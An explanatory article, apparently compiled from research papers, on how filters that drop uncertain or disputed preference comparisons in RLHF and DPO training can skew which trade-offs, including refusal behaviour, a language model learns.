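# How uncertainty-based data filtering biases which values a model learns

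## How does a model learn values from comparisons, and why are the uncertain ones dropped?

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model can answer a question in many ways, not all of them useful, and its developers need to steer it toward the answers people want. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write human preferences as a clear function to optimize, so developers collect preferences and use them as a proxy. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people would choose.

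Before training, developers often discard comparisons that look uncertain, for example because people disagreed about them or because a model could not predict the label. A rule that does this is an uncertainty filter. It can remove mistakes, but it can also remove cases on which people sincerely differ, which would have helped shape the model's values.

Here, a trained model's "values" are the trade-offs it makes in its answers, such as when to refuse a request or whose norms to follow when norms conflict. The term does not imply that the model has inner convictions.

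### From votes to behaviour

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a human rater preferred, but not why. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a collection called MultiPref, in which four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. One of its prompts is "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer says that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other lists some ways. A rater who prefers the first answer may think it wrong to hit a dog, or may just want the model to correct a bad premise. A rater who prefers the list may find the first answer preachy, or may take "physical" to mean a firm hand on the collar.

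To get from such labels to answers nobody has rated, developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one score, r(x, y). They need some assumption connecting scores to votes. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference of their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

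A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73% prefer A, and a gap of 3 means 95% do. Fitting finds the network weights that make the recorded labels most probable, or equivalently that minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the comparisons. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

Suppose three of the four raters prefer the objection in the pet case and the developers train on all four votes. This pair alone would pull the gap toward ln 3 (about 1.1), where the predicted share is 75%. If all four had agreed, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and only the other comparisons and the limits of training would restrain the gap. Under Bradley–Terry, dissenting votes therefore carry information about how large the gap should be.

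Many factors affect that one score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used.

The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, then learns to produce answers that score well. Left to chase the score alone, it would drift toward odd text on which the reward model is unreliable, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution to this problem. With π₀ for the starting model, the best policy is

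π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the growth is steeper when β is small. In the pet case, if the starting model gives the two answers equal probability and the reward gap is ln 3, the odds that the ideal policy objects rather than lists are 3^(1/β) to 1. That is 3 to 1 when β is 1, 9 to 1 when β is 0.5, and about 59,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. When β is small, the sign of the gap therefore matters far more than its size. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but it can still turn a three-to-one split among raters into nearly invariable behavior.

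Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this solution to express the reward as β times the log-ratio of the policy to the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

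### Why a comparison looks uncertain

Sometimes a reward model is uncertain because it lacks relevant data. For example, a model trained mostly on programming questions has little basis for scoring advice about dogs. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and training on more of the relevant comparisons reduces it. A common way to estimate it is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with others.

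In other cases, the rater made a mistake or had no opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which some raters scored the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. One rater scored an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a stock greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, which looks like careless reading. Of the 44 repeated cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, *Position* attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion. Because the paper selected those 44 for their inconsistency, this share does not show how common such ratings are overall. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, gives a broader figure, citing a finding that raters contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

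Raters also disagree when a question is hard. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about finding a generator of a group in modular arithmetic, where one answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A rater who knows the algebra will see the error, but raters who don't will disagree with each other, even though more expertise would lead them all to the correct judgment.

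A comparison can also be contested, meaning that informed raters hold different and stable preferences and would split the same way if asked again next month. The pet question may well be contested in this sense. Most disagreements have less important causes. Zhang and colleagues traced over 75% of the disagreements they examined to influences such as the length or complexity of an answer or an unclear prompt. Some of these influences involve real preferences, such as a liking for short answers, but not moral positions.

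These kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart. One PRISM rater scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive depending on what is on the rater's mind, in which case the rater gave both scores sincerely but had no settled view. The distinctions still matter because each kind of uncertainty has a different remedy. Missing data calls for more data, a label that carries no information can be dropped, a hard question needs an expert, and a contested comparison may not need fixing.

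### Why one score cannot tell these apart

A filter typically uses a single number, such as the share of raters who chose A or the probability a model assigns to that choice, and treats values near one half as uncertain. *What Does Disagreement Mean* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the share of votes is not enough to determine why a comparison is uncertain. The paper describes each comparison by three quantities. The first is the average direction of preference, from −1 (everyone wants B) to +1 (everyone wants A). The second is persistent disagreement, the variance between raters' typical answers. The third is the share of responses that would be ties or abstentions if the interface allowed them. When the interface forces a choice and nobody records who cast each vote, the proportion of A votes depends only on the average direction.

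A 50/50 vote could therefore equally come from a population in which every rater wavers at random, one in which half firmly want A and half firmly want B, or one in which nobody has a preference. Lopsided votes are nearly as ambiguous. By their formula, a 70/30 vote fits any level of persistent disagreement from 0 to 0.84, where the maximum is 1. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help, because all of these populations produce the same votes.

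Questioning raters differently does help. If developers ask each rater the same question twice, persistent disagreement makes raters differ from each other more often than from their own earlier answers, and the difference between those two rates is exactly half the persistent disagreement. An "I have no preference" button reveals the rest. The proof assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, which could be false if the rater remembers it. The larger obstacle is that the necessary data rarely exist. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and one other dataset because more widely used ones lack the repeated items that such checks require.

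Scores computed by a model have a similar limit, since even two of them together can only separate missing data from the other three causes. *RewardUQ* sets out the usual decomposition, which splits the total variance of a label into two scores. The first is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible reward models, which captures missing data. The second is the average variance that remains within each model. It combines the other three causes because Bradley–Terry treats each vote as a random draw governed by one shared reward, and a mistaken vote and a sincere minority vote enter the loss in the same form.

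Work on photographs of faces suggests that this separation is imperfect. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports one score meant to capture ambiguity and another meant to capture the model's unfamiliarity with an image. The ambiguity score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among human raters, and the unfamiliarity score had a correlation of 0.59 with the same disagreement. A filter aimed only at unfamiliar faces would therefore have caught many ambiguous ones too. Answers to chat prompts may behave differently, though there is no obvious reason the two kinds of uncertainty would be easier to separate there.

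### The case for dropping them, and the worry

Developers still have decent reasons to filter, mainly that preference labels are noisy. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point to tired and inattentive raters as a source of noise. They show that the expected training loss on an item is an average of the loss against the true preference and the loss against wrong ones, weighted by the error rate, so the model learns the errors where they are frequent.

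The Bradley–Terry loss makes this worse because it weights each label by the probability the model currently gives to the opposite outcome. If the model predicts A with 95% confidence, a vote for A has a weight of 0.05 and a vote for B has a weight of 0.95, so one mistaken vote for B has as much effect as 19 correct votes for A. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same weighting for DPO.

To estimate how much label noise there is, Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an automated tool for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 47.8% of SHP, which draws on the votes of Reddit users. The SHP figure is hard to accept as an error rate, because if nearly half of its either/or labels were wrong, they would be barely better than coin tosses. More likely, Cleanlab is flagging labels that its underlying model failed to predict for whatever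 reason, which is the confusion that Saravanan and colleagues describe.

Another reason to filter is cost. *RewardUQ* calls good preference data expensive to collect, and filtering prompts before anyone labels them can save raters' time as well as computing. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected the tenth of one dataset's prompts where predicted preferences between answers varied most. It reports that training on these prompts beat the best result from the full set with less than a sixth of the data. Some developers also filter to keep training stable. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which uses DPO to improve safety behaviour, discards pairs whose answers differ only marginally in safety, saying that weak or misleading signals "can destabilize training".

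None of these arguments depends on why a label is out of line with the others. Someone who sincerely prefers the list of ways to discipline a pet, and is outvoted, produces a label that looks the same as a mistake and affects the model just as much. Pan and colleagues' method, for example, leaves out labels where "the preference contradicts the consensus" among similar items. If filters remove contested, minority-held and difficult cases more often than others, the model learns its trade-offs from cases that are easy to agree on, but it still has to answer the rest. Even if the filter removes every comparison like the pet one, the reward model will score the two pet answers by extrapolating from the comparisons that remain, and the policy will then amplify any gap between their scores.

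Minority views can be lost even without filtering. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons already averages over people's preferences, and that a language model tuned to that average may serve some groups badly. A fair test of filtering has to measure what it adds to this effect.

Removing inconsistent raters is the most defensible kind of cleaning, but even that can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful prompts are, and the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had scored the prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. The removal may have corrected for careless raters who lowered the scores,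 or it may have excluded people with a more permissive outlook because they apply it less uniformly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

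## How do filters decide which comparisons are uncertain?

An uncertainty filter gives each comparison a score and drops those on one side of a threshold. Bias depends most on whether the score uses the comparison's own label. A label-free filter uses only the prompt and the two answers, while a label-dependent filter also uses the label or the votes behind it.

In the pet question, three of four raters preferred the objection. Suppose a reward model trained on other data gives the objection a 75% chance of winning. A label-free filter that drops predictions near one half will either keep all four votes, leaving the split at three to one, or drop them all. A label-dependent filter that drops labels given less than a 50% chance will keep the three votes for the objection and remove the one against it. The remaining votes are unanimous, so nothing in the training data keeps the reward gap near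 ln 3.

Both kinds of filter could use the same reward model and may differ only in whether they keep the sign of the reward gap. The absolute gap |r(x, A) − r(x, B)| is the same whichever answer the rater chose, while r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) changes sign with the label. Researchers tend to call either one a "margin", so readers have to check the formula to tell which kind of filter a paper uses.

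### Filters based on raters' answers

The most direct sign of uncertainty is disagreement between raters. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public NVIDIA dataset in which at least three raters scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored the answer. The team kept the three closest ratings, then dropped any prompt where the ratings of either answer still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about a tenth of the samples. In total, quality control excluded about half of the individual ratings from the release. Zhang and colleagues obtained the ratings from before this cut, which gave them about 12,000 pairs, compared with roughly 10,000 in the release.

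Wang and colleagues chose the 2-point limit as a compromise because they recognized that raters can also differ through "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". Their rule measures disagreement about each answer's score, which differs from disagreement about which answer is better. If a strict rater gives two answers 2 and 1 and a generous one gives them 5 and 4, they agree on the order, but the 3-point spread can remove the pair. If one rater gives 4 and 3 and another gives 3 and 4, the pair stays even though they disagree on the order, because their scores for each answer are only 1 point apart.

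*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later NVIDIA dataset, applies the idea directly to comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters score each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no 0 option. They kept the three votes closest together and dropped the pair if those votes spanned more than 2 points, since this suggested that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three votes and rounded to a whole number. Pairs that came out at 0 stayed in the public release but were not used to train reward models.

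Together, these steps let a pair reach the reward model only if its three retained votes are on the same side. Three votes that point in different directions but span only 2 points must be a mix of −1s and +1s, so their average rounds to 0 and the pair is excluded. Some of this unanimity arises because the first step discards dissenting votes. If five raters vote +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, the three closest votes are the positive ones, and the pair enters training as a clear +2, with no record that two raters firmly disagreed.

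Raters can also say how strongly they prefer an answer, so filtering can work with only one rater per pair. In an early example from DeepMind, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that people with different political opinions could accept (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*). Each participant rated six candidate statements on a seven-point agreement scale, which gave 15 possible pairs. The team dropped every pair whose ratings differed by 1 point or less. The model trained faster and did better with this rule than when they dropped only exact ties, even on test pairs from which they had removed only ties.

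The gap is between one person's own ratings, so this rule removes weak opinions, whether or not other people dispute them. It is still label-dependent, and it can change a group's apparent preference. If six people prefer A by 1 point and four prefer B by 3 points, the rule keeps only the votes for B. The risk was smaller in DeepMind's case because the reward model took each participant's written opinion as an input and predicted that person's choice rather than a pooled choice for the group.

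Later pipelines apply the same rule to rubric scores, and the threshold strongly affects which pairs they keep. When *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum gap from 1 to 5, the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. The larger gap also shifted the mix toward pairs in which the preferred answer came from the teacher model, so a rule meant to select clear preferences can also select for who wrote the answers.

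Some filters remove raters instead of individual comparisons. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice and measured each person's consistency with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. They kept the 1,028 of 1,524 participants who scored at least 0.6. This test compares each person's ratings only with their own, so someone with unusual but consistent views passes. The vendor for HelpSteer2 also removed raters who "consistently had low agreement with others", which can exclude people with such views.

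Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look at ordinary chatbot users, whom a developer cannot ask to rate everything twice. They show each user answers from two different models, A and B, and estimate the user's attentiveness η from

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the rate at which the whole population prefers A. The calculation uses neither the prompts nor the answers. If μ is 0.7, a user who picks A 60% of the time has an η of 0.5, and one who picks A half the time has an η of 0, the value for someone tossing a coin. But η cannot go below 0. A user who carefully and consistently prefers B, perhaps because it refuses less, will therefore also end up near 0 and lose all their labels. The formula further assumes that users ask a similar mix of questions. Where they don't, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account.

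### Filters based on a model's predictions

Many public datasets record only which answer won, so developers use a model to estimate how clear the preference was. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores each pair by the reward difference between its two answers, and favors pairs where that difference is high and consistent.

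Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, combine several such differences. One comes from an existing reward model. Others come from small language models that the team trains with DPO on a sample of the data, where the log-ratio of the trained model to its starting point serves as an implicit reward. They clip each difference to a fixed range and rescale it to a probability p that the label is right. For two sources, the combined probability is

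p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Two sources at 0.9 give a combined score of 0.99, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.5. If one source is at 0, the combined score is 0 unless the other is at 1. The team then trains on the top-ranked pairs. In their plots, implicit and external differences correlated only weakly, and many pairs with a high implicit difference had a strongly negative external one, so a pair can look clear-cut by one model's scores and mislabeled by another's.

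Developers can also filter during training. A baseline in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) drops from each training batch the pairs with the lowest implicit differences, so which pairs count as uncertain depends on what the model has learned so far.

Deng and colleagues' filter and this baseline both use the signed difference, so both are label-dependent. *P²-DPO* (2026), which concerns models that process images, comes close to being label-free. It keeps pairs whose log-probability difference under the starting model falls in the central 95% of the distribution, so it drops extremes at both ends rather than close calls. Swapping a pair's label would flip the sign of its difference, but because the differences average almost exactly zero, this would rarely change whether the filter keeps the pair. The variance-based method from *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference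 Optimization* is fully label-free, since it can score prompts before anyone labels them.

A different approach drops the pairs on which several reward models disagree. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper substitute for training several: the same network runs several times with a random part of it switched off each time, and the variation between runs stands in for the variation between models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, use ten runs and calculate

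score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which is largest for a prediction of 50%. If five runs give 0.99 and five give 0.01, the score is 0.64. If all ten runs give 0.5, the score is 0, and the pair counts as certain even though the prediction is a coin toss. For contested comparisons this is an advantage, because a network that had learned that people split evenly could predict an even split on every run and the pair would survive. Real networks may not separate the two so neatly, as the study of face photographs suggested.

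The score is also the same whether the runs agree that the label is right or agree that it is wrong, so it behaves like a label-free score. Wang and colleagues use it to set each pair's chance of selection rather than a hard cut-off, so some uncertain pairs may still be kept. Before this step, they apply a cruder rule, ranking each prompt's answers by reward and keeping only pairs that join a high-ranked answer to a low-ranked one. For six answers, this leaves at most 9 of the 15 pairs. The labels come from a reward model, so the filtering discards no human votes.

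Selective DPO, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, propose, drops the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to calculate the DPO loss on the half it did not train on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, which makes six models in all and three losses for each pair.
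4. Average the three losses, rank the pairs, and train the final model on the easiest ones, in order from easy to hard.

Gao and colleagues keep the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose quality scores come from GPT-4. The best cut-off depends on the model, and on a smaller dataset it rose from 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They suggest tuning it against an outside evaluator, such as the automated benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

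Scoring each pair with models that weren't trained on it ensures that they haven't memorized its label, but the filter still depends on the label because the loss is calculated from it. If the models give the pet objection a 75% chance of being preferred, a vote for it has a loss of 0.29 and a vote against it has a loss of 1.39. Any cut-off between those values removes only the votes against it.

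The crudest test is whether another reward model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran one reward model over five public datasets. In four of them, its rankings matched only 70–80% of the labels, so filtering on this test alone would have removed 20–30% of each. They combined the test with ratings of prompt quality and task type to assemble a smaller mixture called UltraMix.

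*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement on a far larger scale, starting from 40 million public pairs. People first verified a small set using search engines and other tools, and language models labeled similar pairs using the verified ones as examples. After eight rounds, this had produced about 1 million pairs and a strong reward model. An automated stage then kept a remaining pair without further review if that model gave its recorded label more than a 50% chance. Language models judged the other pairs again. A further check used a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A label passed only if it agreed with the gold model and with either the language-model judges or the first reward model.

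For an experimental version, Liu and colleagues also took some discarded pairs, swapped winner and loser, and put them back into training. This recovers a usable example if the original label was a mistake, but if it was a sincere minority vote, flipping it does more damage than deleting it, because a three-to-one split becomes four to zero. Two details of the pipeline limit this concern. The team sent all pairs with original human labels to the first stage, so the automated stage overruled no human raters' labels. Language models also tagged first-stage pairs by how controversial they were, and human raters followed different guidelines depending on the tag.

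The share of data that these filters remove varies enormously:

| Filter | What it removes | Uses the pair's own label or votes? | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater spread (Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2) | Ratings more than 2 points apart | Yes | About 10% of samples in the last step |
| Rater consistency (Bakker and colleagues) | Raters with kappa below 0.6 | Yes | About a third of raters |
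| Stated margin (*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*) | Gaps under 5 points | Yes | 99% of the pairs that pass at 1 point |
| Combined reward gaps (Deng and colleagues) | Pairs with a low difference from any source | Yes | 90% of UltraFeedback |
| Implicit gap during training (*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*) | Lowest signed differences | Yes | 5% or 10% |
| Central band (*P²-DPO*) | Extreme differences at either end | Barely | About 5% |
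| Monte Carlo dropout (Wang and colleagues, 2025) | Pairs on which runs disagree, by sampling | No | No fixed share |
| Validation loss (Gao and colleagues) | Labels that are hard to predict | Yes | 50% of UltraFeedback |
| Model agreement (Liu and colleagues) | Labels that other models dispute | Yes | 35% |

Most of these filters are label-dependent, because a developer who wants to remove wrong labels has to look at the labels. But several of the prediction-based filters have run mainly on data that models labeled, where the dissenting labels they remove come from models rather than people.

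### Selecting the hard cases instead

Some researchers train on pairs that others discard. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a preference-trained model to calculate implicit reward gaps and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They do this because the DPO loss gives little weight to labels that the model already predicts confidently.

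The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the weight depends on the model in training and the gaps come from a different model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* points out that when training starts from the reference model, the model in training gives every pair a gap of zero at the first update. Every pair therefore gets the same weight at that update, however far apart an outside score puts the two answers.

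A more serious problem is that Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, which puts pairs where the scoring model strongly favors the losing answer at the top of the list, ahead of close calls. They call negative gaps undesirable because they suggest that the label is reversed. How many pairs with negative gaps are selected depends on the dataset. Djuhera and colleagues' reward model disagreed with 20–30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets Qi and colleagues use. If Qi and colleagues' scoring model disagreed with even half as many, the selected tenth would consist entirely of pairs with negative gaps.

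This selection could bias a model in the opposite direction from the usual filters, by exaggerating minority views along with mistakes. In the pet case, the one dissenting vote would rank ahead of the three votes for the objection. If only the dissenting vote were kept, the training data would contain a unanimous preference for listing ways to discipline the pet. Ranking by the absolute gap would avoid this. The training set would still contain unusually many close comparisons, which would skew the mix of topics, but the votes on each topic would stay in proportion.

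Developers can also find hard cases and get new labels for them. In the first stage of Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues tested their current reward model on human-verified pairs and used its failures to choose what to label next. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones. For a pair it got right with probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is two pairs at 75% and one at 95%. The new labels are only as reliable as the judges, but this method doesn't use the model's failures to decide which existing votes to count.

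*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines both practices in one pipeline at Huawei, for models that answer questions about images. The pipeline runs four models on each question and keeps only the questions on which they disagree. It then samples new answers and scores them against a checklist written for that question. It keeps a pair if the better answer meets nearly all the essential criteria, the worse one has definite flaws, and the scores differ by a set minimum. The criteria must be objective, to eliminate "variance from subjective interpretations". That requirement is reasonable for reading a chart, but on questions like the pet one, the same pipeline would select for disagreement and then write a checklist under which one side was right.

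### What developers of recent models disclose

Developers of recent open models often avoid close pairs when they construct the data, so there are no discarded pairs to inspect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes "delta learning", which starts from the idea that the difference between two answers matters more than the quality of either. The model's developers therefore pair each answer with a deliberately worse one. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, describes choosing answers near the top and bottom of the reward ranking for each prompt.

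Apertus's developers took their scores for standard prompts from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so Liu and colleagues' choices about which labels to trust also carry over to Apertus, a model built in another country.

*Apertus* handles controversial prompts separately because its developers thought that off-the-shelf datasets and reward models generally neglect the values of particular populations. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, a document of 11 articles that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. The developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97.3% of those who took a side on an article agreed with it. That is weak evidence about contested comparisons, since people can all agree that an AI should handle trade-offs openly and still disagree about which of two answers does so.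 *Apertus* keeps contested prompts in training, but it replaces the raters' votes on them with a single model's charter scores.

Much less is known about the largest commercial models. Djuhera and colleagues note that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, and releasing a model's weights does not guarantee more openness about its data. According to Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 paper, Meta said only that it had used over 1 million comparisons for Llama 2 and 10 million samples for Llama 3, with the Llama 3 figure covering both supervised training and preference modeling. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. Some of their raters must have disagreed, but these companies have disclosed little about what they do with the disagreements.

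## What is in the discarded data?

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and these votes show what a filter on disagreement would discard. MultiPref's votes came from 189 raters, and HelpSteer2's came from about 1,000, all in the United States.

The team counted a pair as diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. MultiPref's raters had reported how strong their preferences were. For HelpSteer2, the team treated a 1-point difference between a rater's two scores as slight and anything larger as significant. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. A unanimity filter would discard more, because it would also drop pairs on which raters disagreed but had only slight preferences. Raters had significant preferences for opposite answers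 in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

### Mostly taste, but also refusals

To find out why raters disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three team members then tested the categories on 50 more pairs from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
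|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

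Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, the raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. These are real preferences, and they can matter to the people who hold them. For instance, a newcomer and a physicist will want different explanations of Schrödinger's cat. But a model does less damage by misjudging length than by misjudging when to refuse.

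Disputes over safety refusals are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless collection, which people wrote to provoke bad answers. How much information about values a filter removes therefore depends on which prompts the developer collected. When HelpSteer2's developers dropped the samples with the most disagreement, they probably lost few safety disputes. Dropping every diverging pair from MultiPref would remove about 3,900 pairs, roughly 600 of them disputes over safety.

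Most of the refusal disputes are about how to decline, since pairs in which both answers refuse are four times as common as pairs in which only one does. In MultiPref, for example, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologized and said that the premise was wrong. Raters who split over these answers disagree about how a model should handle a loaded question. If a developer drops such pairs, the model has to learn how to decline from other examples.

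Refusals may make up a larger share of the most divisive cases than of disagreements overall. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the range of scores that raters would give an answer. They used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real conversations, by how sharply people would split over five leading models' answers. Of the top 50 prompts, 21 (42%) involved one model complying where another refused, compared with 4–5% of the disagreements in the table. The figures are not strictly comparable, because five answers are more likely than two to include both a refusal and an attempt to help. Prompts also ranked higher when answers were likely to receive both the lowest and the highest score, as many refusals are. Even so, if a filter removes only the most divisive few percent of cases, those cases could be largely refusal disputes.

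The table shows what a filter would remove, but not how likely it is to remove each kind of case. If safety disputes come from prompts that make up 16% of MultiPref, dropping the diverging pairs leaves the share of those prompts unchanged. If such prompts make up only 8%, the filter removes them at twice the average rate. Zhang and colleagues do not report the overall share. Their samples are also small. Where they found no safety disputes in 50 pairs, the true rate could still be about 6%. Their agreement with each other about causes was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

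There is better evidence about which cases a filter would remove for judgments of harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 5,692 seed prompts at 11 levels, from 0 (benign) to 1 (plainly harmful). They chose 150 of the results, mostly from the middle of the range, and asked 100 people to score all of them for harm from 0 to 100. The scores varied most for prompts written at levels 0.4 to 0.8. A filter on rater spread would remove many of these borderline requests and keep the clear cases at either end, although a model needs borderline examples to learn where to stop helping. The raters scored prompts rather than comparing answers, so the pattern may be weaker in preference data.

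Filters based on a model's predictions would discard a different mix of data. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the gap between a standard reward model's scores for two answers was no better than chance at identifying diverging pairs, because the model often scores one answer much higher even when people are split. A label-free filter that drops pairs with small gaps would therefore keep many diverging pairs. A label-dependent filter would often keep these pairs too, but delete the votes for the answer the model scores lower.

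### Answers without an opinion behind them

Some labels deserve to be discarded. Ghafouri and colleagues base their case for this on sixty years of survey research, starting with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered because someone asked. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

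The PRISM rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 is the paper's clearest example. To find others, the team searched for near-duplicate exchanges that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 and kept the 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They classified each case by what the exchange was about, how good the answer was and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

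The 25 non-attitudes all came from undemanding exchanges: all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, and seven of the eight factual questions. In 14 of the 44 cases, including the question about Kanye as a role model, the paper concluded that raters had formed an opinion on the spot and could have formed a different one another day. Four more cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

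This pattern is encouraging for filtering because it suggests that the emptiest labels come from exchanges that don't involve values. But the method partly produces the pattern, since the coders classified cases by whether a preference was plausible, and they decided that nobody could have one about "Hello". Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics, which is far too few to show that people rarely give empty answers on those subjects.

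The paper's wider count doesn't show how common empty answers are either. Of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM, 136 (about a fifth) were scored inconsistently. But in 71 of those 136, the rater saw two different texts, nearly always because the model's answer was different, and a different answer can deserve a different score. The paper doesn't report how many true repeats received consistent scores. Also, someone who wavers between 50 and 100 when scoring a greeting may still reliably choose the better of two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be the more direct task.

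A second test used PluriHarms to see whether wording alone changes people's scores. The team found three pairs of prompts that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request to maximize its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. The whole panel also scored the first version higher on average, 80 to 65. The wording may have swayed the raters, or they may have read the second request as closer to a legitimate engineering goal, in which case the two prompts were not equivalent.

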